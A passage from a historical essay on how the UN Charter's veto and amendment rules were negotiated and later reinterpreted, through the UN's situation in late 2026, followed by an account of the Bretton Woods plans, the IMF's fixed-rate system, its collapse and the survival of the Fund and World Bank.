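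It is harder to show that a particular clause of the Charter came from London. In February 1944 the two governments exchanged agendas that were already almost the same, with an assembly, a council, a court and a secretariat. The Soviet and Chinese plans later that year had the same four parts, and so had the League. The four governments had talked to each other, so their plans were not independent, but the basic structure would probably have been similar whoever drafted it. Who drafted the Charter mattered more for details such as the Military Staff Committee, or the Secretary-General's right to bring a matter to the Council, which was also a British idea.

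### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

At Dumbarton Oaks, from August to October 1944, the three main powers agreed on nearly everything except the veto. Engelsberg Ideas' *Dumbarton Oaks* (2024) describes the compromises. The Soviet Union wanted an organisation for security alone, but accepted economic and social work. The Soviet Union and China both wanted an international air force, but the others refused. The Chinese delegates joined only after the Soviets had finished, because Moscow would not negotiate with them as equals, and they added nothing of substance to the text.

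The delegates could not agree whether a permanent member could veto action in a dispute it was party to. The Soviets insisted that it could, and the British disagreed. The Americans leaned towards the Soviet position until the British persuaded them otherwise. The disagreement nearly ended the talks, and the three governments published their proposals with the voting rule left blank.

Under the compromise adopted at Yalta, any Council member that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends how to settle it peacefully. But every permanent member keeps its veto over sanctions and the use of force, even if it is the one that attacked. *United States Delegation Memorandum* (US State Department, 1945), the American delegation's notes for the meeting, warned that the American public and smaller nations might reject the organisation without this compromise.

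Roosevelt might well have accepted less. In January 1945 his new secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, recorded a second-hand report that the president expected to give in to the Soviets on this point if they dropped their demand for seventeen votes. The US State Department published the entry in its diplomatic papers.

Accounts also differ on who invented the compromise. Stettinius told the American delegation in May 1945 that Roosevelt had "thought out the formula himself", according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945). Ehrhardt traces it to a suggestion that Jebb made at Dumbarton Oaks, and counts it among the ideas for which British officials let the Americans take the credit. His source is his own doctoral thesis, so a second historian needs to confirm the claim. But Stettinius had a reason to exaggerate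 Roosevelt's part, because he was trying to hold reluctant delegates to the late president's promise.

### San Francisco

Most of the delegations at San Francisco had had no say in the proposals, and many objected to the veto. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, could accept it for the use of force but saw no good argument for letting one great power block a peaceful settlement that both parties wanted. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a report to the acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, records that fourteen other countries strongly supported this view in committee and nine opposed it, including the four powers that sponsored the conference.

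Several American delegates privately agreed with Evatt. At the meeting on 26 May, Senator Arthur Vandenberg said he accepted the Yalta formula only because he had to. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, said he could agree to something he did not believe in, but would not claim to believe in it. Nelson Rockefeller thought it impossible to justify a veto over peaceful settlement. They kept to the formula anyway, because Moscow would have treated any attempt to change it as a breach of faith.

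Forde and Evatt cabled home that on 1 June the Soviet ambassador had gone further, presenting a ruling from Moscow that the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, said that the Americans and British would appeal to Stalin and warn him that the Charter might otherwise fail. The Soviets gave way, and The Spectator (1945) reported on 14 June that no great power would be able to prevent discussion. The smaller states won the right to be heard but did not get the decisions they wanted.

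| | American draft, December 1943 | Dumbarton Oaks, October 1944 | Charter, June 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent members | United States, Britain, Soviet Union, China | The same four and France | The same five |
| Elected members | Three, or three to eleven; possibly none at first | Six | Six |
| Votes needed for enforcement | Two-thirds of the council, including either all permanent members or three-quarters of them | Left open | Seven of eleven, including all permanent members |
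| Vote of a party to a dispute | Does not count | Left open | Must abstain on peaceful settlement, may vote on enforcement |

Van der Merwe and Hadshar are therefore right that the great powers did most of the work before the final conference. But the voting rule, which mattered most to them, was one of the last things they settled, and they were still arguing over what it meant three weeks before the signing.

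### How the Council votes

Each member of the Security Council has one vote. The Council originally had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision. Since 1965 it has had fifteen and needs nine. Any nine votes are enough on procedural questions, but on everything else the text of Article 27 requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

The elected members therefore have some blocking power too. Even if all five permanent members agree, they still need four of the ten elected ones, so seven elected members voting together can stop them. Before 1965 the five needed only two of the six elected members. The enlargement also allowed nine elected members to carry a procedural motion against all five permanent ones, which the previous six were too few to do.

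The sponsoring powers agreed at San Francisco that the decision on whether a question was procedural would itself be open to a veto. *Article 27*, a United Nations record of the Council's early voting, describes how this worked in June 1946, when nine of the eleven members supported a resolution to keep Franco's Spain on the Council's list of matters. Eight members then held that the vote was procedural, but two permanent members disagreed, so the resolution failed. In 1948 one permanent member used the same method to stop the Council from setting up a body to investigate the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

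In September 1950 the Nationalist Chinese delegate, whose government held China's seat on the Security Council, tried and failed to block an invitation to the People's Republic of China to send a representative to a debate on Taiwan. Seven members voted for the invitation, and nine agreed that it was procedural and therefore not subject to a veto. The Nationalist delegate claimed that his vote against had blocked it. The Council's British president ruled that it had not and put the delegate's challenge to a vote. No member voted for or against the challenge or abstained, and the president declared that his ruling stood.

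### Changing the text

Under Article 108 of the Charter, two-thirds of all members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, an amendment needs 129 votes and 129 ratifications. Any 65 states can therefore block it, and any permanent member can block it alone by refusing to ratify.

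States can block a change to the Charter by inaction. The Assembly's threshold is a share of all members, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. A permanent member can also block a change by never ratifying it. Ratification follows each country's own constitution, and the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators could block a change that every government in the world supported.

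Evatt complained in 1945 that this gave the great powers "a right of veto in perpetuity". Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a general conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto that decision, but all the permanent members would have to ratify any changes. Members have never held such a conference. The Charter only put a proposal for one on the Assembly's agenda in 1955, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the conference itself was scheduled for that year.

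The Charter's five amendments so far all came into force between 1965 and 1973. Two enlarged the Economic and Social Council, one enlarged the Security Council, one adjusted the Security Council's voting majority, and one made a matching change to the rule on review conferences. The permanent members do not always use their right to block amendments. When the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council in December 1963, Nationalist China was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by the end of August 1965.

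Decolonisation had more than doubled the membership by then, and none of the five permanent members wanted to be the one that shut the new states out. The change also left their own seats and vetoes intact, and no proposal to alter either has come close to succeeding.

### Winning over the Senate

Roosevelt's officials and the British both planned with the Senate's rejection of the League in mind. When Hull pressed for talks in May 1944, Alexander Cadogan, the head of the Foreign Office, warned his colleagues not to seem to be "drawing back". Roosevelt rejected separate regional councils partly because he and Hull thought the American public would not support joining a Council of Europe or of Asia.

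The administration secured statements of principle from Congress long before there was a text to oppose. On 21 September 1943 the House of Representatives passed the Fulbright Resolution, which favoured "appropriate international machinery" to keep the peace. The Senate followed on 5 November with the Connally Resolution, which called for an international authority with power to prevent aggression. The resolutions left the details open but made it awkward to reject the whole idea later.

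Republicans also had a real part in the negotiations. Vandenberg and Stassen were full delegates, and John Foster Dulles, the party's leading voice on foreign policy, advised them. Their reluctance about the Yalta formula helped Stettinius. They had argued over the wording line by line and got some of their changes into the final statement, so they could defend the Charter at home as partly their own work.

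The State Department meanwhile ran its first large publicity campaign. It sent an eight-page pamphlet containing the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people and distributed a film about the proposals. The commander of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, wrote to 12,000 local posts. The Union for Democratic Action, a political group, gave out a million copies of a cartoon brochure, *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton Oaks*.

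Polls also showed growing public awareness and support. In figures van der Merwe and Hadshar take from Schlesinger, 43% of Americans had heard of Dumbarton Oaks in December 1944, 52% in February 1945 and 60% in March. Support for holding the San Francisco conference was 60% after Roosevelt's address to Congress in January and 80% after Yalta. By April, 94% knew the conference was coming.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit the publicity for the rise in support from 60% to 80%, but its effect can't be distinguished from that of the news. The rise came after the Yalta summit, which was on every front page, and the war in Europe was ending. Attitudes had probably also shifted earlier, with the attack on Pearl Harbor. The campaign may have helped, but its size is not evidence that it did, and nobody compared towns that received the pamphlets with towns that did not.

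The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2, a margin large enough that it would still have passed even if any one of these efforts had been missing.

### What could have gone differently

The veto itself was very likely. The Soviet planning paper written after the Tehran Conference in late 1943 already required unanimity, and Stalin never dropped that requirement for enforcement. The British instructions of July 1944 also required every great power's agreement for the use of force. The American option of letting three powers outvote the fourth was an alternative, but it is hard to imagine the Senate accepting it either.

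Van der Merwe and Hadshar reach the same conclusion, but partly for a wrong reason. They write that Congress had rejected the League because it gave the United States no veto. The League's Council required unanimity, so the United States would have had a veto, as the Chinese delegation pointed out in 1945. In 1920, senators had objected instead to the promise to defend other members' territory.

The veto also weakens strategic restraint as an explanation of the Charter. The United States gave up the power to block peaceful settlement of its own disputes, and pressed the Soviets to do the same, but it kept the power to block any Council sanctions or military action against itself. Wertheim, in *Instrumental Internationalism*, argues that American planners took up the idea of a world organisation in 1941 and 1942 because they saw it as an indispensable tool for leading the world after the war.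 Ikenberry could answer that a leader binds itself in order to keep leading, but the Charter did little to bind the United States.

The rule about a state's own disputes could much more easily have turned out differently. Washington changed sides on it, and in January 1945 Roosevelt apparently expected to lose. But the rule has had little effect, because members preferred not to argue over what counted as a dispute and who was a party to it. In MacAskill and colleagues' terms, the rule was contingent but not very significant.

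France's seat depended on more specific choices. The American draft of December 1943 left France out. The British wanted France included as a European partner against a revived Germany and a possibly hostile Soviet Union, and as a counterweight to the United States. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute the British position mainly to Churchill, but Jebb and Webster wrote the French seat into the delegation's instructions, and the Foreign Office had considered one since its first plans. If the British had not pressed for the seat in 1944, France could have tried again once it had recovered, but it would then have needed an amendment to the Charter, and no country has ever gained a permanent seat that way. So the British push in 1944 may explain why France has had a veto for eight decades, rather than only why it got one a few years early.

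After 1945 the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed matters well short of war, above all to keep out new members. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that both the United States and the Soviet Union had vetoed such matters within a couple of years, and that this set the pattern for broad use of the veto. But the United States did not cast its first veto until March 1970. For 25 years it usually had enough support on the Council to defeat a proposal by ordinary votes.

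Much of the veto's breadth also came from the agreed text. In May 1945 Evatt read the Yalta formula as applying the veto to every step of peaceful settlement, and the sponsoring powers confirmed most of that reading in their joint statement that June. Members could have narrowed the veto later, as the Security Council's British president did over Taiwan. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended that the five permanent members agree on when to refrain from using it. They met on two days in October and agreed only to consult each other before important decisions. With the Cold War under way, they were unlikely to develop an unwritten custom of restraint.

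The wording on human rights was easier to change than the veto, because no great power cared about it as much. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals mentioned human rights once, in the section on economic and social cooperation. The Charter mentions them in its preamble, among the purposes of the organisation and in several later articles. The State Department had invited the campaign groups behind this change to attend, but left out both isolationists and supporters of world government. The invited groups had no success on security or the veto.

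Governments could accept the Charter's human rights language with little risk because Article 2 forbids the UN to intervene in matters that are essentially domestic. Without that language, some declaration of rights would probably have appeared anyway, since the American states adopted their own in the spring of 1948, months before the Universal Declaration. But such a declaration might have remained regional, and the UN would have had a weaker basis for working on human rights.

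### Change without amendment

Members have changed how the UN works far more than they have changed the Charter's text. The most useful change allows the Security Council to pass a decision when a permanent member abstains, although Article 27, read literally, requires every permanent member to vote in favour. The United Nations counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions that passed this way between 1946 and 1954, including the 1949 recommendation to admit Israel. A few elected members objected that the Council had no right to alter the Charter, but all five permanent members had accepted the practice.

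Suppose that each permanent member independently has a 70% chance of supporting a resolution, a 20% chance of abstaining and a 10% chance of opposing it. The literal rule requires all five to support it, which would happen about 17% of the time. In practice, a member can abstain to let a resolution pass without endorsing it, so the rule requires only that none of the five oppose it, which would happen about 59% of the time.

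The Council soon extended its practice on abstentions to absences. The Soviet delegate stayed away from January to the end of July 1950 in protest at Nationalist China's seat, and during that time the Council backed the defence of South Korea. The Soviet Union called the resolutions illegal, but the other members replied that absence was the same as abstention. The Soviets returned on 1 August and did not try another long boycott.

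That November, the Assembly tried to get around the veto with a resolution called Uniting for Peace. Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet at short notice and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. This is hard to reconcile with Article 11 of the Charter, which requires the Assembly to refer any question on which "action is necessary" to the Council. The Assembly's recommendations also don't oblige any state to take part. But a call for an emergency session counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

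Peacekeeping began in a similar way. The Charter does not use the word, and provides for persuasion in one chapter and force in the next. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, so the Assembly met under the 1950 procedure and sent lightly armed troops to stand between the armies. The troops needed Egypt's consent, and they left in 1967 when Egypt told them to. Later missions, most of them under the Council, have usually needed the host country's consent too.

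Two permanent seats also changed hands without an amendment. In October 1971 the Assembly voted by 76 to 35 to recognise the government in Beijing as China's representative, in place of the Nationalists in Taiwan. The United States had fought this for two decades and voted against it, but accepted the result and stayed in the UN. In December 1991 Russia informed the Secretary-General that it was taking over the Soviet Union's seat, and nobody objected. Article 23 still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics in the United Nations' text of the Charter.

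All this is close to what path dependence predicts. Members who could not or would not amend the Charter reinterpreted it instead. It also fits the idea that governments fear what a reform might lead to, since a formal amendment on Russia's seat in 1991 would have invited Germany, Japan and India to ask for seats too.

Informal change did not save the Military Staff Committee or the troops it was meant to help command. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute this to Cold War tensions, but Britain's Chiefs of Staff disliked the plan before the Cold War began. Ehrhardt reports that in April 1944 they worried that setting troops aside for the Council would tie down forces Britain needed to move around its scattered empire. They also doubted that the Soviets could be brought into such a scheme.

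The practices that survived required little of the great powers. Abstaining places no burden on a government, and it can decline to join a peacekeeping mission. The Council's standing forces, by contrast, would have required all five powers to commit troops before knowing which war the troops would be used in.

### The UN in late 2026

The United States has been leaving parts of the UN system while staying in the UN itself. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. It had also given notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026.

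The UN has been short of money for longer. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the regular budget but has been far behind on its payments. Members owed a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned them that the organisation could run out of cash by July. The Assembly had already cut the regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before.

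Guterres started a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025, in the organisation's eightieth year. Under it, the UN is looking for savings, reviewing the thousands of tasks that members have given it over the decades, and considering merging agencies. None of this requires changing the Charter. Changing the Security Council's membership would need 129 ratifications, and the UN was running too low on cash to wait for them.

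Vetoes still stop the Council where a permanent member has a close interest. Russia has blocked action on its invasion of Ukraine, and in September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza for the sixth time in the war. Two months later the Council endorsed an American plan for Gaza by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Under the literal text of Article 27, their abstentions would have defeated the resolution.

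The same voting rule has delayed the choice of Guterres's successor. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation. A candidate needs nine votes in the Council, with no permanent member voting against, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 6th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. Council members test support in straw polls, which are informal secret ballots. After the sixth, on 16 October, none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The ninth, on 20 November, was also inconclusive. Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, reports that the American ambassador told candidates without enough support to "step aside". The United States has quit dozens of other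 bodies, but it evidently still thinks this appointment is worth fighting over.

In the tenth ballot, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica, led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against. Two of the four came from permanent members, according to leaked results in Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Without the veto, she would have needed only nine votes in favour.

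Guterres's term ends on 31 December. If the Council is still divided then, members have a precedent for acting without it. In 1950 the Soviet Union blocked a second term for the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, and the Assembly extended his term by three years without the Council's recommendation. The Soviets refused to deal with him afterwards, and he resigned before the extension ended.

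## The Bretton Woods rules and institutions from 1944 to today

UN members kept the Charter's text but changed how they applied it. IMF members broke the organisation's central rules between 1971 and 1973, rewrote its treaty in 1978 to match what they were already doing, and kept the organisation itself.

The rules came out of two rival plans. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote the British one, and Harry Dexter White, a US Treasury official, wrote the American one. Both men wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1930s, when governments restricted payments abroad and devalued their currencies to undersell each other.

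### Keynes's bank and White's fund

A country that spends more abroad than it earns has to pay the difference in something foreigners will accept. Its central bank keeps reserves of gold and foreign money for this. When the reserves run low, the country has to borrow, devalue or cut its imports, often through a recession. A country that earns more than it spends can add to its reserves indefinitely, so most of the pressure to adjust falls on countries that spend more than they earn.

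Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, a bank whose only customers would be central banks. It would keep their accounts in a new currency, bancor. A country in deficit could run an overdraft up to a limit called its quota, and a country in surplus would build up a credit. Members could transfer bancor to each other but never withdraw it, so the Union could not run out of bancor.

In 1942 Opie sent Washington a version under which both creditors and debtors would pay charges (*The Counselor of the British Embassy (Opie) to the Assistant Secretary*, 1942). Suppose a country has a quota of 100 and an average balance of 60, whether in credit or in debt. Each year it would pay 1% on the 35 above a quarter of its quota and another 1% on the 10 above half of it, for a total of 0.45.

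The Spectator (1944) called this the plan's "revolutionary feature", but it was mild. A charge of 0.45 on a balance of 60 is less than 1%, and Keynes wrote that the charges were not absolutely essential. A large creditor would have to discuss remedies such as lower tariffs, but it would make the final decision itself. A large debtor could lose the right to draw on its account, so even under Keynes's plan, debtors would have faced more pressure than creditors.

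White's plan called for a fund to which members would contribute gold, their own currencies and government securities in advance. The fund could lend what it held or what it could borrow. Riddle (1943), in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, calculated how much each plan might require the United States to provide. Keynes's quotas totaled about $30 billion. If every other country had used its full overdraft and the United States had been the only creditor, Americans would have supplied nearly $26 billion of goods in return for bancor. White's plan committed them only to their own subscription, perhaps $2 billion.

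| | Keynes's plan, 1943 | White's plan, August 1943 | IMF, as adopted in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts | Members' subscriptions | Members' subscriptions |
| Total size | About $30 billion | At least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Main reserve asset | Bancor | Gold, with "unitas" as a unit of account | Gold, and in practice dollars |
| Pressure on creditors | Charges and discussions | A report with recommendations | Other members may ration purchases of a currency declared scarce |
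| American share of votes | About 14% | At most 20% | About 28% |

Riddle found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to pay interest on money that others owed it. He also thought debts under Keynes's plan might in practice reach about $13 billion, half the theoretical limit. The United States gave and lent Western Europe roughly that much between 1948 and 1952 under the Marshall Plan, its programme of reconstruction aid. Americans were evidently willing to supply the money, but through a programme that Congress controlled.

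### What the conference adopted

Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), each IMF member declared a par value for its currency, in gold or in US dollars at their 1944 value of $35 per ounce of gold. Members had to keep everyday exchange rates within 1% of par.

A member could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles left undefined. The Fund could not object if the total change from the first par value was 10% or less. If the change was within a further 10%, the Fund had to accept or reject it within 72 hours if the member asked, and it could take longer over anything larger. It could not use a member's domestic policies as a reason to refuse a necessary change. Britain in particular had wanted this freedom to adjust its exchange rate, after years of unemployment under a rigid link to gold.

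Each IMF member's quota determined how much it paid in, how much it could draw and most of its votes. For example, a member with a quota of 100 might have paid 25 in gold and 75 in its own currency. Each year it could then use more of its own currency to buy 25 of other currencies, until the Fund held 200 of the member's currency. It could buy 125 in total over five years, but the first 25 only replaced the gold it had paid in.

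Each member got 250 votes plus one for each $100,000 of its quota. The American quota of $2.75 billion gave the United States 27,750 votes out of about 99,000, or 28%, and its share rose to about 32% when the Soviet Union decided not to join. Changing quotas required four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block a change alone. Time magazine had reported in 1943 that White's proposal gave the Americans an effective veto.

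Members also agreed to lift restrictions on current payments, which are mainly for goods and services, once they had recovered from the war. But they could permanently control movements of capital, such as money that investors shift abroad to escape a devaluation. White and Keynes both thought governments could not hold exchange rates steady and also pursue full employment if investors could move money freely.

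The scarce-currency clause was the only remaining pressure on creditors. If so many members wanted dollars that the Fund might run short, it had to declare the dollar scarce, and members could then restrict purchases made in dollars. The Fund never did so, even in the late 1940s, when most of the world was short of dollars. It lent so little in those years that its own supply never came close to running out.

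The conference's other creation, the World Bank, began with an authorised capital of $10 billion. Articles appended to the American *Bretton Woods Agreement Act* required countries to join the Fund before joining the Bank.

### Whose design it was

The historian Benn Steil presents the conference as White's victory over Keynes, a cleverer but careless opponent. An extract from his book *The Battle of Bretton Woods*, in Brunswick Group's *Winning the Argument, Losing the Deal*, describes how the dollar got into the text. Keynes had resisted giving the dollar any special status. On 6 July 1944 White's deputy told a committee that adding the words "gold-convertible currency" was an insignificant change. A week later an Indian delegate asked what the phrase meant, and the British delegate Dennis Robertson suggested writing "gold and United States dollars" in one clause. White sent the matter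 to a drafting committee of his own technicians, who made the change throughout the document. Keynes was busy with the World Bank negotiations and noticed only after he had left the conference.

The change in wording that Keynes missed probably mattered less than Steil implies. *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System* (Bordo, 2017) says that the Articles treated currencies as equals in principle, and that the dollar came to dominate in the 1950s because the American economy was large and its financial markets were open and deep. The United States was also the only member that tied its currency directly to gold. Central banks would have had little else to hold even if Keynes had caught the change.

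Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, argues from White's economic papers that the Fund followed the American plan partly because of American power and partly because White believed more strongly than Keynes in including many countries and in monetary discipline. Steil revived old charges that White had spied for the Soviet Union, but INET's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods* rejects them as unproven. Even if true, the charges would explain little about the Fund's design, since Stalin refused to join, partly because he feared American control.

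Eric Helleiner, a political economist, disputes the idea that the conference was a contest between two men. In *International Policy Coordination for Development* (2015), he traces parts of White's drafts to American dealings with Latin America. White had arranged short-term loans to the region from 1936 and drafted a plan for an Inter-American Bank, which Congress never approved. He then used the same ideas in his plans for the Fund and the World Bank.

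Helleiner (2015), in *India and the Neglected Development Dimensions of Bretton Woods*, draws on newly published transcripts and archival records to argue that poorer countries contributed ideas too, contrary to Steil's claim that few delegations beyond the American, British and Canadian ones did. Well over half the delegations came from poorer regions. China had prepared its own plan in 1943, with charges on surplus countries much like those in Keynes's plan. Mexico led a successful effort to have the World Bank give development loans fair consideration alongside reconstruction loans. Latin American delegates helped win a clause that lets the Fund waive its lending limits for countries with unusual needs, such as exporters of a single crop. India asked for a larger quota and for help turning its wartime claims on Britain into usable money, but got neither.

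Helleiner is convincing about who took part and about these clauses. But the size of the Fund, the reserve asset and the duties of creditors ended up close to what the American Treasury wanted, and the poorer countries that sided with Keynes could not change that.

### Dollars, gold and the Triffin dilemma

The monetary system took nearly fifteen years to start working as planned. Europe had little to export after the war, and the United States held about two thirds of the world's monetary gold. When Britain made sterling freely convertible for current payments in July 1947, holders sold so much of it that the government suspended convertibility after five weeks. Eight European countries restored convertibility only in December 1958.

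Members learned that they could break the Fund's rules. France set up multiple exchange rates in 1948 and lost access to the Fund's money until 1952, but it was receiving Marshall aid, so the loss mattered little. Britain gave the Fund one day's notice of its 1949 devaluation. Canada let its currency float in 1950, in breach of the Fund's Articles, and did well enough that it kept the float for more than a decade.

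Once the system was running, its weakness was the supply of reserves. As trade grew, central banks needed larger reserves to defend their par values, but the stock of monetary gold grew too slowly to meet the demand. Figures in Garber (1993), *The Collapse of the Bretton Woods Fixed Exchange Rate System*, show the world's monetary gold rising from $40.6 billion in March 1961 to $41.6 billion at the end of 1967, or about 0.4% a year. World trade grew by more than half in the same period.

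Central banks filled the gap with dollars. The United States supplied these dollars by lending, investing and giving away more abroad than it earned from its trade surplus. But any foreign central bank could exchange its dollars for gold at the US Treasury at $35 an ounce, so each dollar added to the world's reserves was another claim on American gold.

In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin explained why this could not go on, a problem now known as the Triffin dilemma. If the United States stopped supplying dollars, the world would run short of reserves, and trade and output would suffer. If it continued, foreigners' claims would outgrow the gold backing them, and holders would begin to doubt that they could all be paid.

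| Billions of dollars, rounded | End of 1949 | End of 1959 | End of 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American gold stock at the official price | 24.6 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| Dollars held by foreign governments and central banks | 3 | 10 | 51 |
| All short-term dollar claims held by foreigners | 7 | 20 | 68 |
| Gold per dollar of all foreign claims | $3.50 | $0.98 | $0.15 |

Foreign claims grew by about 11% a year in the 1950s while the US gold stock shrank, and claims overtook gold at around the time Triffin published his warning. Private foreigners could not demand gold from the Treasury, but they could sell their dollars to a central bank that could. Official holdings alone passed the gold stock in 1966, at over $14 billion against $13.2 billion, according to the IMF's *Money Matters*.

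The 1971 column exaggerates the gradual trend. More than half of that year's official holdings were newly acquired, because central banks bought huge amounts of dollars from people selling them as the system broke down. But even at the end of 1970, foreign governments held about twice as many dollars as the United States could have redeemed for gold.

The Articles did let the Fund address the problem by changing every member's par value against gold by the same proportion, which would raise the dollar value of the gold stock without altering exchange rates. Covering the official claims of 1971 would have taken a gold price of 35 × 51/10.2, or $175 an ounce. But every member with at least a tenth of the quotas had to approve, so the United States had a veto, and it did not want to use the procedure. A higher price would have favored governments that had hoarded gold over those that had kept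 their reserves in dollars, and holders would have expected further increases.

### Was the collapse inevitable?

Most banks survive even though they never hold enough cash to pay all their depositors at once. Some economists in the 1960s thought the United States was in the same position. It took short-term deposits from foreigners and invested long-term abroad, and until 1971 it still sold more goods and services than it bought. Garber agrees that having enough claims to start a run does not make a run profitable.

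But the system depended on confidence in the dollar, and after 1965 American policy gave holders of dollars reasons to worry. Bordo blames the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for expanding the money supply during the Vietnam War. Prices rose faster in the United States, and dollars flowed out to Europe and Japan. To hold their par values, central banks there had to buy those dollars with newly created money, which spread the inflation. Triffin had feared a shortage of reserves and a depression, but by the end governments held more dollars than they wanted.

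Fixed exchange rates that governments could change only rarely were also an easy target for speculators. In November 1967 Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40. Someone who had changed £1 million into dollars beforehand could buy back about £1.17 million afterwards. If Britain had not devalued, they might have lost 1% in fees and interest. Given those figures, selling sterling was profitable on average whenever the chance of devaluation was above about 6%, and the selling itself made devaluation more likely.

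Capital controls were supposed to prevent this. White's first drafts obliged members to help enforce each other's controls, for example by refusing deposits that had left another country illegally. New York bankers objected, and the final Articles permitted such help but did not require it. Traders also found they could speculate through ordinary commerce, by paying some bills early and others late. Mandatory help would have made evasion harder but would not have stopped traders from timing their payments this way.

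American inflation made the system end sooner, but it would probably have ended eventually even if American prices had stayed steady, because neither the gold problem nor the one-way bets had a solution that governments would accept. Bordo also notes that growth was unusually high and stable while the system worked, though countries rebuilding after the war had many other reasons to grow quickly.

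### From August 1971 to the amendment of 1978

Pressure first appeared in the gold market. In 1961 the United States and seven European central banks formed the Gold Pool to keep the London price at $35 an ounce. France then began exchanging its dollars for gold, and accounted for $2.8 billion of the $3.3 billion that the American stock lost between early 1962 and late 1966. After the British devaluation, buyers moved from dollars into gold. The Gold Pool sold $3 billion of gold in four months, including $400 million on 14 March 1968, and then stopped. From then on, central banks traded gold with each other at $35 and let the private price float.

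On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments and put a 10% surcharge on imports. In December the main powers agreed on new par values, with gold at $38 an ounce, but the United States did not promise to resume sales. It devalued the dollar again in February 1973, to $42.22 an ounce, and the following month the major currencies began to float.

The Articles still required par values, so for years nearly every large member was in breach of the treaty. An amendment that took effect on 1 April 1978 ended the breach by letting each member choose its own exchange-rate arrangement, provided that it does not tie its currency to gold. The amendment also makes the Fund responsible for overseeing members' policies. Members could bring par values back with 85% of the votes, which again requires American consent.

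This is a hard case for the theory of strategic restraint. When the rule became a burden, the United States dropped it without asking the Fund, much as realists would expect. Other governments disliked how it was done, but they stayed in the Fund and within a few years agreed to legalise the result.

### How the Fund and the Bank survived

When par values ended, the Fund lost its main rule but kept most of its stated purposes. Its first article commits it to monetary cooperation, the growth of trade, freer payments, and loans that give members time to correct a deficit. Garber points out that these tasks remained after 1973. The richest countries let their currencies float and soon stopped borrowing from the Fund, but many poorer ones still fixed theirs to the dollar or another major currency and ran out of reserves, so the Fund lent to them instead.

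The Fund had begun to change earlier, setting up a facility in 1963 for countries whose export earnings had suddenly dropped. From 1970 it issued special drawing rights, a reserve asset somewhat like bancor, but too late and in amounts too small to save the old system. Latin America's debt crisis in 1982 led the Fund to manage countries' debts, and after 1989 it advised formerly communist states on building market economies.

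The World Bank changed purpose sooner. Its first loans went to rebuild Western Europe, but it could never have matched the Marshall Plan and moved into development lending. Its early leaders were close to Wall Street and wary of large loans to poor countries. Under pressure from newly independent states and others, members added an arm for cheap loans in 1960. Helleiner sees this and the Fund's 1963 facility as a return to ideas from the 1944 conference that American officials had dropped after Roosevelt's death. On this view, the change of purpose was smaller than it looks, at least for the Bank.

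The Fund and the World Bank had a large financial advantage over the UN because neither has to collect its running costs from members each year. The Fund earns interest on its loans and owns a large stock of gold. World Bank members paid in only a fifth of their original capital and guaranteed the rest, which allowed the Bank to borrow cheaply from investors and lend at a small margin. Both institutions could keep their experienced staff between crises, and governments that needed a loan quickly had nowhere comparable to go.

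Weighted voting gave the United States, the strongest member, a reason to stay. By the 1980s its share of votes in the Fund had fallen below 20%, which would have ended its veto under the original rule that major decisions needed four-fifths of the votes. But in 1969 members had begun raising that requirement to 85%, partly because the countries of the European Economic Community wanted a joint veto of their own. The United States now has about 16.5% of the votes, just enough to block these decisions. It also has enough votes to block amendments to the World Bank's articles.

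The encyclopedia article *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* finds that the two bodies have rarely acted against American foreign policy goals. This fits the realist explanation that they survived because they were useful to the United States. Path dependence better explains why other members stayed. In December 2010 governments agreed to give emerging economies a larger share of votes in the Fund, but the US Congress held up the change for five years. During that time China and other countries founded two new development banks, but none of them left the Fund or the World Bank.

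### Trade without an organisation

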